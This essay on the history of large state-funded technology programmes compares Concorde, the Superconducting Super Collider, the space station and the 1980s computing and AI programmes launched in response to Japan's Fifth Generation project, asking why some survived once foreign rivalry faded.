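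Wilson told the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, that British ministers did not think the project economically justified, according to BBC News' *Benn in battle over Concorde plan* (2005). Denis Healey, the chancellor, wanted to cancel Concorde, or to stop after 16 aircraft if France would not agree to cancel and the compensation was too high. Benn argued that cancellation would upset the public more than his colleagues believed and would harm industrial relations in places like Bristol. His department put the number of jobs that depended on Concorde at up to 21,000, but Benn later put it at a quarter of a million.

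The French files would be better evidence of what Paris wanted, but Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, remembered overwhelming public opposition to cancellation, from left to right. The French Communist Party could not dismiss Concorde as an aircraft for the rich, because the Soviet Union was building a supersonic airliner too. When Wilson met the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, on 19 July 1974, they took about 15 minutes to decide that the honour of both countries was involved, according to Binning. They agreed to Healey's second choice, completing the 16 aircraft already in production, and made no further commitment, as Wilson told the Commons (Hansard, 1974).

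### Who bought Concorde, and who paid

The 74 options that 16 airlines held in 1967 were weak evidence of demand. They only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called them "phoney orders". In July 1972 British Airways' predecessor, BOAC, ordered five aircraft and Air France ordered four. The American airlines dropped their options six months later, and no other airline bought the aircraft. The two governments eventually gave unsold aircraft to British Airways and Air France, so that each had seven.

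British manufacturers spent £368 million on production and received £147 million from sales, including engines and spares. Those receipts came largely from British Airways, a nationalised airline that relied on the government for capital. In 1979 the government let the airline write off what it had paid in return for 80% of any future surplus, but there was none. By the end of 1980 Concorde had cost British public funds £849 million, or £2,007 million at 1979 prices, according to Hansard (1981). The second figure is equivalent to about £36 for each person in the country.

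In 1984 British Airways paid £16.5 million for the stock of Concorde spares and took over the support costs from the government. The airline could fly Concorde at an operating profit, but only because taxpayers had covered the capital cost, which had been written off.

### The boom and the fight for New York

Overland bans on sonic booms affected Concorde's market more than the noise dispute at New York. In 1962 British officials had counted almost every route over 1,000 miles outside Russia and China as possible business. They thought people would tolerate the boom if Concorde stayed subsonic below 35,000 feet. But an American ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in 1973, so when the American airline Braniff began flying Concorde between Washington and Dallas in 1979, it had to stay subsonic. Braniff ended the service in 1980 because it lost money.

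Airport noise was a separate problem. Concorde's makers had aimed to match the noise level of the Boeing 707 and did so, but by then new subsonic engines were quieter and noise rules were stricter. In February 1976 the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, approved flights to Washington and New York for a trial of up to 16 months. Washington flights began in May, but the Port Authority, which ran Kennedy Airport in New York, had banned the aircraft. The authority accepted that Concorde could meet its noise limit of 112 decibels, but said it was worried about low-frequency noise and public reaction and needed more time to assess them.

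The airlines sued, and a federal judge, Milton Pollack, ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the ban. An appeal court disagreed. But the US government had questioned in a brief whether the authority was taking unreasonably long to decide, and Pollack then ruled that it was. The appeal court upheld him, and flights to New York began on 22 November 1977. The US government had helped a foreign supersonic airliner into New York six years after Congress stopped funding an American one.

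The dispute delayed Concorde's only lasting scheduled route by 18 months, but it can't explain the lost sales, because Pan Am had dropped its options three years before the ban. Doubts about access to New York may still have discouraged airlines earlier. Benn went to the United States in about 1971 because he feared such restrictions, and in 1974 he told the Commons that New York, Tokyo and Sydney might refuse the aircraft because of its noise.

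### Was it fear of the rival?

Britain and France kept funding Concorde through several serious reviews after costs had risen, but the evidence that they did so for fear of a rival is weak. If competition had been the main reason, support should have fallen when Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Instead, the two governments confirmed production of 16 aircraft in April 1972, and that December Britain raised its production loans from £125 million to £350 million.

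The market for Concorde was too poor even for a sole producer. Concorde's supporters could argue for continuing after a rival withdrew, because the remaining producer earns large profits in the subsidy model. But the British figures of 1974 assumed that Concorde had no Western competitor, and they still showed that Britain could lose £120 million to £250 million on production if the makers sold 100 aircraft. Airlines had reserved Concordes largely because they feared that other airlines would have them, and Owen thinks the American cancellation made Concorde's prospects worse.

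The American airliner had some influence before 1971, as Trend's brief shows. But by 1968 ministers also saw that a stronger rival could help Britain withdraw from the project. If delays reduced Concorde's lead over the American airliner, airlines would order fewer Concordes, and Britain would have a better legal case for leaving.

The fate of other aircraft projects suggests that the cost of withdrawing helped keep Concorde going. By April 1965 the Labour government that kept Concorde had cancelled three British military aircraft, including the advanced TSR-2 bomber, although each provided jobs and technical prestige. None had a foreign partner that could sue. Britain also left the Airbus project in 1969, and France withdrew from a joint military aircraft without paying any penalty. Both joint projects were at earlier stages than Concorde, so the treaty was not the only difference.

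Michell thought that European policy mattered more than the legal advice, since decisions on Concorde kept coinciding with Britain's attempts to join the European Economic Community. But *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of the Airbus withdrawal, recounts that Charles de Gaulle vetoed the first application in 1963, soon after Britain signed the Concorde treaty. Trend pointed out in 1967 that continuing Concorde had not softened French opposition. By 1974 Britain was already a member, and jobs and the French reaction seem to have mattered more.

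The Soviet Union, which had no partner to compensate and no contested vote to lose, withdrew the Tu-144 from passenger service in 1978. The aircraft had won no known foreign orders, and Aeroflot, the state airline, carried passengers on only one route, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. That May an improved version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew, and Aeroflot stopped the passenger flights within days. The fire explains the timing, but the aircraft also had little left to offer the state. It had already flown before Concorde, and another accident with passengers aboard would have damaged the prestige that justified it. Aeroflot could easily move its passengers to ordinary jets. Soviet engineers went on developing the improved version into the early 1980s, so the programme outlasted the passenger service by several years.

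## Why did the space station survive 1993 when the Super Collider did not?

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and the United States lost the rival that had justified much of its spending on science and space. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted on two expensive programmes that dated from the Cold War. On 23 June it kept the space station by one vote. The next day it voted by 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The same members voted on both programmes with the same budget deficit in mind, so comparing the votes gives unusually good evidence of what keeps a programme going after its rival has gone.

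### A machine to beat CERN

A particle collider speeds up two beams of particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The Super Collider would have sent protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and made them collide at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the best American machine, at Fermilab near Chicago. Physicists hoped to learn why particles have mass. Many of them thought the explanation was the Higgs boson, a particle that nobody had yet found.

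The rival was CERN, the laboratory near Geneva funded jointly by European governments. In 1983 its physicists found the W and Z particles. Americans had hoped to find the W themselves with Isabelle, a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, but magnet problems had delayed it. Crease (2004), in *CERN, the US and the W*, recalls a New York Times headline, "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". George Keyworth, Ronald Reagan's science adviser, told American physicists in *Let's be frank about US science* that they had no choice but to strive to regain the lead. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), he offered to support a machine costing about ten times as much as Isabelle if the government's physics advisers would recommend cancelling Isabelle, and they agreed unanimously.

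Reagan approved the collider in January 1987. In a speech published by the Reagan Library (1988), he called it "a visible symbol of our nation's determination to stay out front". He was talking about prestige and economic competition. LegiStorm's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993) reports that Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), expected the collider to bring no direct benefit to national security.

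Competition with Europe also made the Super Collider bigger. In 1984 European physicists settled on a plan for a 14 TeV collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel CERN was already building for another machine. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that an American collider of 20 TeV would have been too close to this to count as regaining the lead. He thinks the choice of 40 TeV was mainly political, though supporters presented it as a scientific necessity. In late 1989 the designers needed roughly $2 billion more to make the machine reliable. Wolfgang Panofsky, founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, proposed reducing it to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions, but nearly everyone else objected. Opponents were already asking why American physicists didn't simply join the Europeans, and a smaller machine would have given them more reason to ask.

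### From $3 billion to $11 billion

In 1982 physicists put the cost of the Super Collider at $2 billion to $3 billion. The estimate was $4.4 billion when Reagan approved the project, $5.9 billion two years later and $8.25 billion in January 1991. Victor Rezendes, who oversaw energy and science at the GAO, told a House committee in June 1993 that the total would exceed $11 billion.

Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, added $1.2 billion to the 1991 figure for costs that the Department of Energy had left out, much of it for the detectors that would record the collisions. He added at least $1.6 billion more because the Clinton administration planned to spend less each year and finish three years later, which meant paying staff and overheads for longer and buying the remaining parts at inflated prices. The collider's laboratory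 had calculated that with $550 million a year from the federal government, and no change in how it built the machine, it would never finish, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. The administration planned to spend $551 million in 1995, though it promised larger sums later.

### Asking the rival to pay

As the price rose, Congress wanted other countries to share it. In 1990 the House passed a bill that capped federal spending at $5 billion and required foreign contributions to cover 20% of the cost. The Department of Energy then set a target of $1.7 billion from abroad. By September 1992 it had obtained about $15 million, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). Most of that came as discounts. For example, the laboratory agreed to pay Russian institutes $5.6 million for equipment that it valued at $14.8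 million at American prices, and counted the difference as a Russian contribution.

Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN for most of the 1980s, thought it had been unclear from the start whether the Super Collider was a national or an international project. In *All Eyes on Europe*, Schopper (1994) recalls a working group on particle physics that the leading industrial countries set up in 1982. Every government except the American one wanted a single, coordinated world programme. American officials insisted on a national project because they doubted that the president would approve anything else, but they still asked the other governments for money.

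The promise to beat Europe gave Congress a reason to fund the Super Collider, but it discouraged European governments from contributing. They would have been helping to build a machine meant to put their own physicists in second place, and as junior partners they would have had little say in how it was run. If the United States had offered equal partnership, it would have had to give up the claim that had won Reagan's support. George H. W. Bush tried to promise both international partnership and American leadership. In *Remarks on the Superconducting Super Collider*, Bush (1992) said the country should work "with international partners the best we can, but that we remain out front".

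Western European governments had already committed most of their physics money to CERN, so the Department of Energy was counting on Japan for more than $1 billion. Japanese officials told the GAO that they were considering whether the collider could become an international project instead of an American one, and that they wanted strong support from Congress first. Many in Congress wanted foreign money before they would support the collider. Each House vote against the project made a Japanese contribution less likely, which made the next vote harder to win.

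South Korea offered the collider 240 person-years of work by its scientists and engineers, who would gain training. American officials replied that the collider should not be just a training ground, and they would not guarantee Korean companies a chance to bid for the magnets. The Scientist's *SSC Debate* reports the same attitude in the House in 1989, where both sides wanted foreigners to share the cost but did not want to give up the technological spin-offs.

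In early 1993 Bill Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter from the president asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion for the collider. Riordan found memos about it in Clinton's presidential library. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent it. His security advisers apparently thought that helping Russia, the former rival, was more important than overtaking the current one in physics.

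### The votes

The table gives the main House votes on the two programmes, counted by whether they supported or opposed the programme, whatever the wording of the motion. Most of the figures come from Physics Today's *Collision Course* and from bulletins by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), such as *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993).

| Date | Programme | For | Against |
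|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Collider | 331 | 92 |
| June 1992 | Collider | 181 | 232 |
| July 1992 | Station | 237 | 181 |
| 23 June 1993 | Station | 216 | 215 |
| 24 June 1993 | Collider | 150 | 280 |
| 28 June 1993 | Station | 220 | 196 |
| 19 October 1993 | Collider | 143 | 282 |
| 29 June 1994 | Station | 278 | 155 |

The Senate rescued the collider in 1992 and in September 1993 voted by 57 to 42 to keep it. This time the House rejected the compromise that negotiators from the two chambers had reached, and on 21 October the negotiators ended the project. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, and contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel. Congress used the whole $640 million it had planned for construction that year to close the project down, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993), so cancellation saved nothing in the first year.

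### Why the House ended the collider

Members who voted against the collider mostly talked about its cost. Jim Slattery of Kansas, who proposed ending it in June 1993, told the House, "This vote, in one word, is about money." The federal deficit was about $300 billion, and many of the 114 new members had come to Washington to cut it. The space station was expected to cost $25 billion even in a smaller version, which was more than the collider. Cost therefore explains why both programmes were in danger, but not why the collider was cancelled and the station was kept.

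The end of the Cold War affected both programmes, so it is also a weak explanation for why only one survived. It helps explain why physicists had lost influence, since Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, traces their power after 1945 largely to the link between physics and national security. The timing also fits. The House strongly supported the collider in June 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, and voted to end it three years later. However, a recession and more than $2 billion of extra cost came in the same period.

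The collider lost more than half of its support in four years, even though its official rival, CERN, was still planning the LHC in 1993. If fear of CERN had kept the collider funded, that support should have held up. Rivalry with a laboratory in Switzerland seems to have mattered little to most members of Congress once they no longer saw physics as part of national defence.

Foreign money is a clearer difference between the two programmes. Canada, Japan and the European Space Agency had already spent about $3 billion on the station. In *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, called the collider's failure to attract international support a "principal factor" in its cancellation. Robert Walker of Pennsylvania, a supporter of the collider and the senior Republican on the House science committee, said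 in May 1993 that it might be time to "consider pulling the plug" if other countries would not share the cost, according to AIP's *Opening Round in Superconducting Super Collider Debate* (1993).

Physicists also gave Congress reasons to vote no. Many in other fields of physics feared that the collider would take money from their own research. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the campaign against the collider, said he became an opponent after James Krumhansl, president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told him that its value was "highly overrated". Riordan thinks the split among physicists weakened the collider's broad support in the House, although nobody has counted how many other members it led to change their minds.

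Riordan himself argues that the project failed because it was beyond the capacity of the people running it and too large for any one country to pursue mostly alone. The few thousand American particle physicists had never managed anything so big. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building on open land in Texas instead of next to Fermilab added about $2 billion, and many experienced physicists did not want to move there. James Watkins, a retired admiral who was Bush's energy secretary, brought in engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists. The project had no working system for tracking costs and schedules until late 1992. Rezendes found that project managers knew of cost increases they had not recorded in the official accounts.

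Poor management explains much of the collider's cost growth and bad reputation, but it probably did not decide the votes in 1993. On 30 June, six days after the House voted, John Dingell's investigations subcommittee questioned the managers under oath for nine hours. O'Leary, whom supporters had expected to defend the project, said its laboratory lacked leadership and good judgment. Yet only two more members voted against the collider in October than in June. Members had apparently made up their minds before the worst of the evidence came out, although the GAO had been reporting problems since February.

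CERN's LHC had serious trouble too. In 1996 CERN expected it to cost 2.8 billion Swiss francs. By 2009 the cost had passed 4.3 billion, and an accident in 2008 had disabled dozens of the magnets. But the LHC did not need a legislature's approval every year. A council of government representatives dealt with its problems, usually by consensus. Riordan thinks a collider of about 20 TeV, or a smaller addition to an existing American laboratory, would probably have survived. Nobody can test that, and a cheaper machine would have been harder to present as a way of beating Europe.

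The loss from coming second, L in the break-even rule, was small because a country can take part in a foreign laboratory's research, and read its results, without having built the laboratory. About a fifth of the physicists working at CERN were already Americans. CERN asked the United States for roughly $400 million towards the LHC, far less than the $9 billion or so still needed to finish the Super Collider. The United States and other countries outside CERN agreed to contribute to the LHC. In 2012 CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, which the LHC had produced while running at only about half its planned energy.

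### One vote in June

Reagan had also defended the space station as part of a race with other countries. In a 1988 speech, he asked whether the country could afford to "wait for others to pass us" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). NASA planned to have the station, called Freedom, in orbit by the end of the century. In the 1992 debate, Mary Rose Oakar of Ohio warned that "Japan and France are waiting in the wings" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Both countries were in fact partners in the station, France through the European Space Agency.

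On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 against killing the space station, according to *House of Representatives*, a Los Angeles Times column of recent votes. But that famously close vote was only on NASA's authorisation, and five days later the House approved the appropriation by a margin of 24 votes.

Supporters hadn't expected such a comfortable margin. Over those five days NASA and the White House lobbied hard. Daniel Goldin, the agency's administrator, told the Los Angeles Times (1993), "We hit the phones". Clinton and O'Leary sent letters praising the collider but, according to Physics Today (1994), did not telephone opponents or undecided members.

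NASA had also just spent three months redesigning the station to make it cheaper, which gave doubtful members a new plan to vote for. Louis Stokes of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, said he would support the station only if NASA immediately accepted an outside panel's recommendations on management (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993).

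Jobs were the clearest difference between the programmes. Physics Today put the number at stake at some 75,000 for the station and about 4,000 for the collider, and called jobs a decisive factor. AIP later estimated that ending the collider would affect about 15,000 jobs, still far fewer than the station's total. The collider's laboratory boasted of placing 20,000 orders in 46 states and Puerto Rico, but these were worth nearly $800 million in total, an average of only about $40,000 each. Schopper thought that only Texas and Louisiana would have profited much from the collider. Members from other states therefore had no strong reason to defend it, although the House had backed it by 331 to 92 seven months after the government chose the Texas site.

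The prospect of jobs did not persuade every member of the House. Charles Schumer of New York said that the station would bring his state 153 jobs at more than $126,000 each, and called it a "boondoggle".

Cancelling the station would also have saved less than its opponents might have hoped. The proposal to end it would have cut its 1994 funding only from $2.1 billion to $1.2 billion, because NASA would still have had to pay to close its contracts. The United States had already spent $11.2 billion on the station, which made cancelling it look more wasteful than cancelling the collider.

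Saving the station in June may also have made the collider's defeat that month heavier. Jim Chapman, a Texas Democrat, told Physics Today that members "didn't want to nail both programs" but did want to show some fiscal discipline. Of the 114 new members, 63 voted against the station and 81 against the collider, a gap of 18. The gap in the whole House was 65, so most of the difference came from returning members.

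### Russia as a partner

Foreign rivalry was nearly absent from the station debate of 28 June. AIP published excerpts from nine speeches, and in them no speaker named a country that might overtake the United States in space. Paul Kanjorski of Pennsylvania argued against the station by pointing out that "the Soviet Union was first in space, and they are no more". Dana Rohrabacher of California argued that, with the Cold War over, the station would give useful work to the engineers who had helped win it. He called this "defense conversion" and denied that the station was a jobs bill.

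That September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to plan a joint station. In December the existing partners invited Russia to join, and Freedom became the International Space Station. In the 1960s the United States had feared what Soviet engineers might achieve. American officials now worried that Russian rocket engineers who lost their jobs would sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles, and they argued that the joint work would prevent this and support Russia's new government. NASA also expected Russian equipment and experience to save time and money.

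The agreement with Russia cannot explain why the station survived in June 1993, because it came more than two months later. It may explain why the station was much safer from cancellation afterwards. In June 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to end it. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributes the result to an intensive effort by the White House and NASA, and lists the redesign, cost-cutting and the agreement with Russia as key factors.

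The number of members voting against the station fell by 60 from the first vote of June 1993. There had been no general election since then, so nearly all the change came from members who had changed their minds. These figures can't show how many of them switched because of Russia. By then members could also see the better management that Stokes had asked for, and those who wanted to show discipline had already done so by helping to end the collider. The agreement with Russia probably won some votes, but the evidence that it was decisive is weak.

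Russia had reasons to join the station that did not apply to Europe and the collider. The Europeans had a successful laboratory, money from many governments and a plan for their own machine. Russia had long experience of running space stations, and Mir was still in orbit, but the country was short of money to replace Mir. The United States could also include Russia without giving up control. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the station as a project with a lead country, in which NASA made the main design and planning decisions and the partners supplied modules and components. Supporters could therefore still present the station as American leadership, and the participation of a former rival had become one of the reasons to fund it.

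## What happened when governments funded computing and AI to match Japan?

By the early 1980s, Japan, an ally, was the country whose technology most worried many American and European officials. Its companies had taken a large share of the car and consumer electronics markets, and they had overtaken American firms in memory chips within a decade. In autumn 1981 the Japanese government presented plans for a new kind of computer built for AI. Over the next three years the United States, Britain and the European Community all started computing programmes, and supporters of each cited Japan as a reason. These programmes are the closest precedents for the AI spending of the 2020s, because governments paid for AI research partly in response to a foreign AI project.

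### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) called its project the Fifth Generation because it expected the new machines to follow four earlier types of computer, each built from a different kind of electronic component. The machines were meant to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, an approach called logic programming, using many processors at once for speed. MITI also wanted Japan to stop copying foreign computers and produce its own innovations.

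The project ran for ten years from 1982, with another year to finish the work. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. They built working parallel computers. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel assessed the technical results in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He praised the researchers for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and for the large gains they got from parallel processing.

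The project had very little commercial success. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a disastrous failure and recounts that the market ignored even the software that MITI gave away. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that the project's main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. MITI's decision to give the software away fits this explanation. If this is right, foreign governments were alarmed by a project that was not designed to beat their companies.

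MITI seems to have let the project finish, although the Asia Business Daily presents the end of funding in 1992 as a withdrawal of support. The ten-year plan ended that year, and Nakamura and Shibuya date the completion of the work to March 1995. Watkins, drawing on a New York Times report of June 1992, notes that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, and that Japan was already starting another joint computing programme.

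### Selling Strategic Computing

The main American response came from DARPA (formerly ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready to advance, and that American universities had talented researchers but too little money after the lean 1970s. He suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own. Japan's announcement helped Kahn, who already had a proposal, much as Sputnik had helped people with existing proposals for science funding.

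The best account of what followed is *Strategic Computing* (2002) by Roland and Shiman, two historians whom DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying. It shows that the rival named in the proposal changed between drafts. In the first version, from September 1982, Kahn justified the level of spending by competition with Japan. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI, and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan. The public plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), begins with "critical problems in defense".

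Competition with Japan mattered most in Congress. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that the Japanese were about to take over an American invention. Other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as an alarmist, but legislators took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and recommended giving the agency substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

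Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that it was well behind the United States and heading in the wrong direction. They cited the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians, and he said he had used the threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. This is a late recollection, but Cooper had little to gain from admitting it, and his account fits the way the drafts changed. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the bill on 8 December 1983.

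### What the billion dollars bought

DARPA promised three demonstrations: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's expert system would need about 6,500 rules and would have to run at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

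A Defense Science Board report of December 1984 endorsed the military uses, but two members dissented. One was Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers. He doubted that AI was ready, and feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists".

Funding soon fell short of the plan. The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from Roland and Shiman. The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

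| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over the four years, Strategic Computing received about three-quarters of what DARPA had planned. Part of the 1985 shortfall arose because DARPA moved some chip research to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. The later cuts came because Congress ordered reductions in military research and Reagan signed a law in December 1985 that imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. They had little to do with the programme's results. Reagan exempted missile defence, which was aimed at the Soviet Union, so other defence programmes had to absorb its share of the cuts. Strategic Computing was not exempt, although Japan's Fifth Generation project was then only about a third of the way through its ten years.

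DARPA's own leaders also had other priorities. In 1987 they spent $100 million on an aerospace plane, almost as much as on all of Strategic Computing.

The programme's results were uneven. The Navy got a system that checked the readiness of its Pacific ships in 90 minutes, which had taken staff about 15 hours. In 1990 the Army used another system to plan moving a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Researchers built a speech system that recognised a thousand words with 94% accuracy, and DARPA helped bring parallel computers from the laboratory into practical use. The driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant never became the machines that DARPA had promised. Expert systems worked in the settings they were built for but could not easily be moved to others, so the programme never achieved the general-purpose machine intelligence at the top of its plan.

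Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, found that no annual report or congressional testimony mentioned the Strategic Computing programme after 1988. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, cut the programme's AI work. His successor restored some of the money for more modest projects. By 1990 the programme's parallel computers were becoming part of a separate effort called High Performance Computing, which grew into a government-wide programme. Strategic Computing had spent $1.0 billion by 1993. Congress never voted to end it, and federal money for fast computers continued under the new name.

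DARPA scaled back its AI goals between 1987 and 1990, while Japan's Fifth Generation project was still running and before the press wrote it off in 1992. The failure to meet those goals therefore came before the Japanese threat faded, which helps to separate the effects of the two. If fear of the Japanese project had been keeping the AI work alive, DARPA would have had a strong reason to persist in those years.

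Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, but they credit many companies and programmes. They record the view that Japan had chosen the wrong path before the United States responded. On that view, Japan's chance of success had been low all along, so under the break-even rule Strategic Computing had little loss to prevent and needed other benefits to justify its cost. The United States spent about 2.4 times as much as MITI, although the two budgets covered different work.

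### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies had meanwhile started their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, and they formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in September 1983 with 19 members. Each paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then paid for the research programmes it chose. The companies put in $300 million over eight years.

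Many of the companies were wary of federal money because of its red tape. The government helped them mainly by changing the law. A 1984 act cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that companies could face for joint research, and more than 173 research consortia had registered by 1991. MCC's members wound it up around 2000.

MCC weakens one of the arguments for Strategic Computing. Cooper said he had found industry without vision and unwilling to change, but at that time companies were pooling money for research on computer design and software that overlapped with DARPA's. Firms mostly wanted results within three to five years, so there was still a case for public funding of longer-term work, though a narrower one than Cooper suggested.

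In Britain, a committee under John Alvey, British Telecom's head of research, reported in 1982, and ministers announced the Alvey programme on 28 April 1983. Industry, universities and government laboratories would together do £350 million of research over five years on software, chips, expert systems and how people use computers, with the government paying about £200 million. Lord Trefgarne, the minister who announced it in the House of Lords, said that Japan was making "a major national initiative" and that individual companies could not be expected to respond alone (Hansard, 1983).

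The same debate shows that the threat from Japan did little to increase funding. The public money came from three departments' planned spending. Alvey's committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers limited the government's share to 50% for all of them, which cut the public contribution from £234 million to about £200 million. When Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report.

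The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credits the programme with getting competing companies to work together and drawing leading scientists back to Britain. Alvey was due to end in June 1988. A second committee had recommended a successor, but in November 1987 a minister told the Commons that the government was still considering the advice (Hansard, 1987). Ministers then settled for a much smaller national programme and relied more on European research. Japan's Fifth Generation project still had four years to run, so the end of the Japanese threat was not the reason. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis, examines why a government that preached staying out of markets had funded Alvey at all. That belief is a more likely reason for the government's reluctance to repeat the programme.

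The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, lasted longest. It began in 1984 with 1.5 billion ecus (the Community's unit of account) over five years, half from the Community and half from the companies and universities taking part. The Community more than doubled the total for the second phase and kept the programme going until 1998. The European Commission had justified ESPRIT by pointing to both American and Japanese companies, so the end of one Japanese project made little difference to its case. ESPRIT was also meant to get researchers in different European countries to work together, a purpose that did not depend on any rival. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought this cooperation was the Fifth Generation's main effect abroad. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalls that European companies and universities had previously had very little contact,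 even within one country.

### SEMATECH and the chip industry

Japan's gains in chips were much easier to measure than its progress in AI. The American share of the world chip market fell from over 50% in 1982 to about 38% in 1987, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. In 1987 a Defense Science Board task force called dependence on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips an "unacceptable situation". The armed forces relied on better electronics to offset the larger forces of the Soviet Union and its allies, so the loss of market share was a military problem as well as an economic one.

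Congress agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chipmakers with a budget of about $200 million a year. The government's share came from the Defense Department. SEMATECH first planned to develop advanced manufacturing in a model factory in Austin, Texas. By October 1991 that factory stood partly empty, and the consortium had turned to helping the American companies that made chip-making equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

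American chipmakers overtook their Japanese rivals in market share in 1992. SEMATECH's supporters credited the consortium, and Congress's auditors found that it had helped the industry's technical position. MIT Technology Review (2011) lists other causes: a 1986 trade agreement that gradually reduced Japanese competition, a recession in Japan and a shift by American firms to more profitable kinds of chip. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects. SEMATECH (1997), the consortium's final report to the Pentagon, compares the $848 million of federal money with $34.7 billion in tax revenue from member companies. This greatly overstates the return, because the companies would have paid much of the tax anyway.

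Public money continued for four years after the recovery. In 1992, GAO's *Federal Research* reported that DARPA planned to phase out its support, but the consortium's members wanted it to continue. Their argument for funding had changed from catching up with Japan to defending the lead the country had just regained, and in 1993 their stated mission became keeping the United States "number one". In July 1994 the consortium's board voted to do without federal money, and the last appropriation, $50 million, came in fiscal 1996.

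Giving up the subsidy also helped the members, who had put in $863 million themselves. It freed them from federal audits and let them concentrate on work that benefited them. Until then SEMATECH had mostly improved equipment that any chipmaker could buy, member or not. Few publicly funded programmes give up their money voluntarily, and SEMATECH could because its members had profitable businesses of their own. Neither Apollo's contractors nor Concorde's builders had another customer for what they were making.

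### From the Earth Simulator to exascale

Rivalry has lasted longest in supercomputing. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC built in Yokohama to model climate and earthquakes, became the fastest computer in the world, about five times as fast as the American machine it displaced. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, called it "Computenik", a reference to Sputnik.

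Congress passed an act in 2004 to revive American supercomputing, and the Department of Energy began building large machines for civilian science at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That November, an IBM machine took back first place from the Earth Simulator. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories were already steady buyers of fast computers. The United States had stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the laboratories needed simulations to check that old warheads would still work. They owned the machine that the Earth Simulator had displaced, and the IBM machine was built for them.

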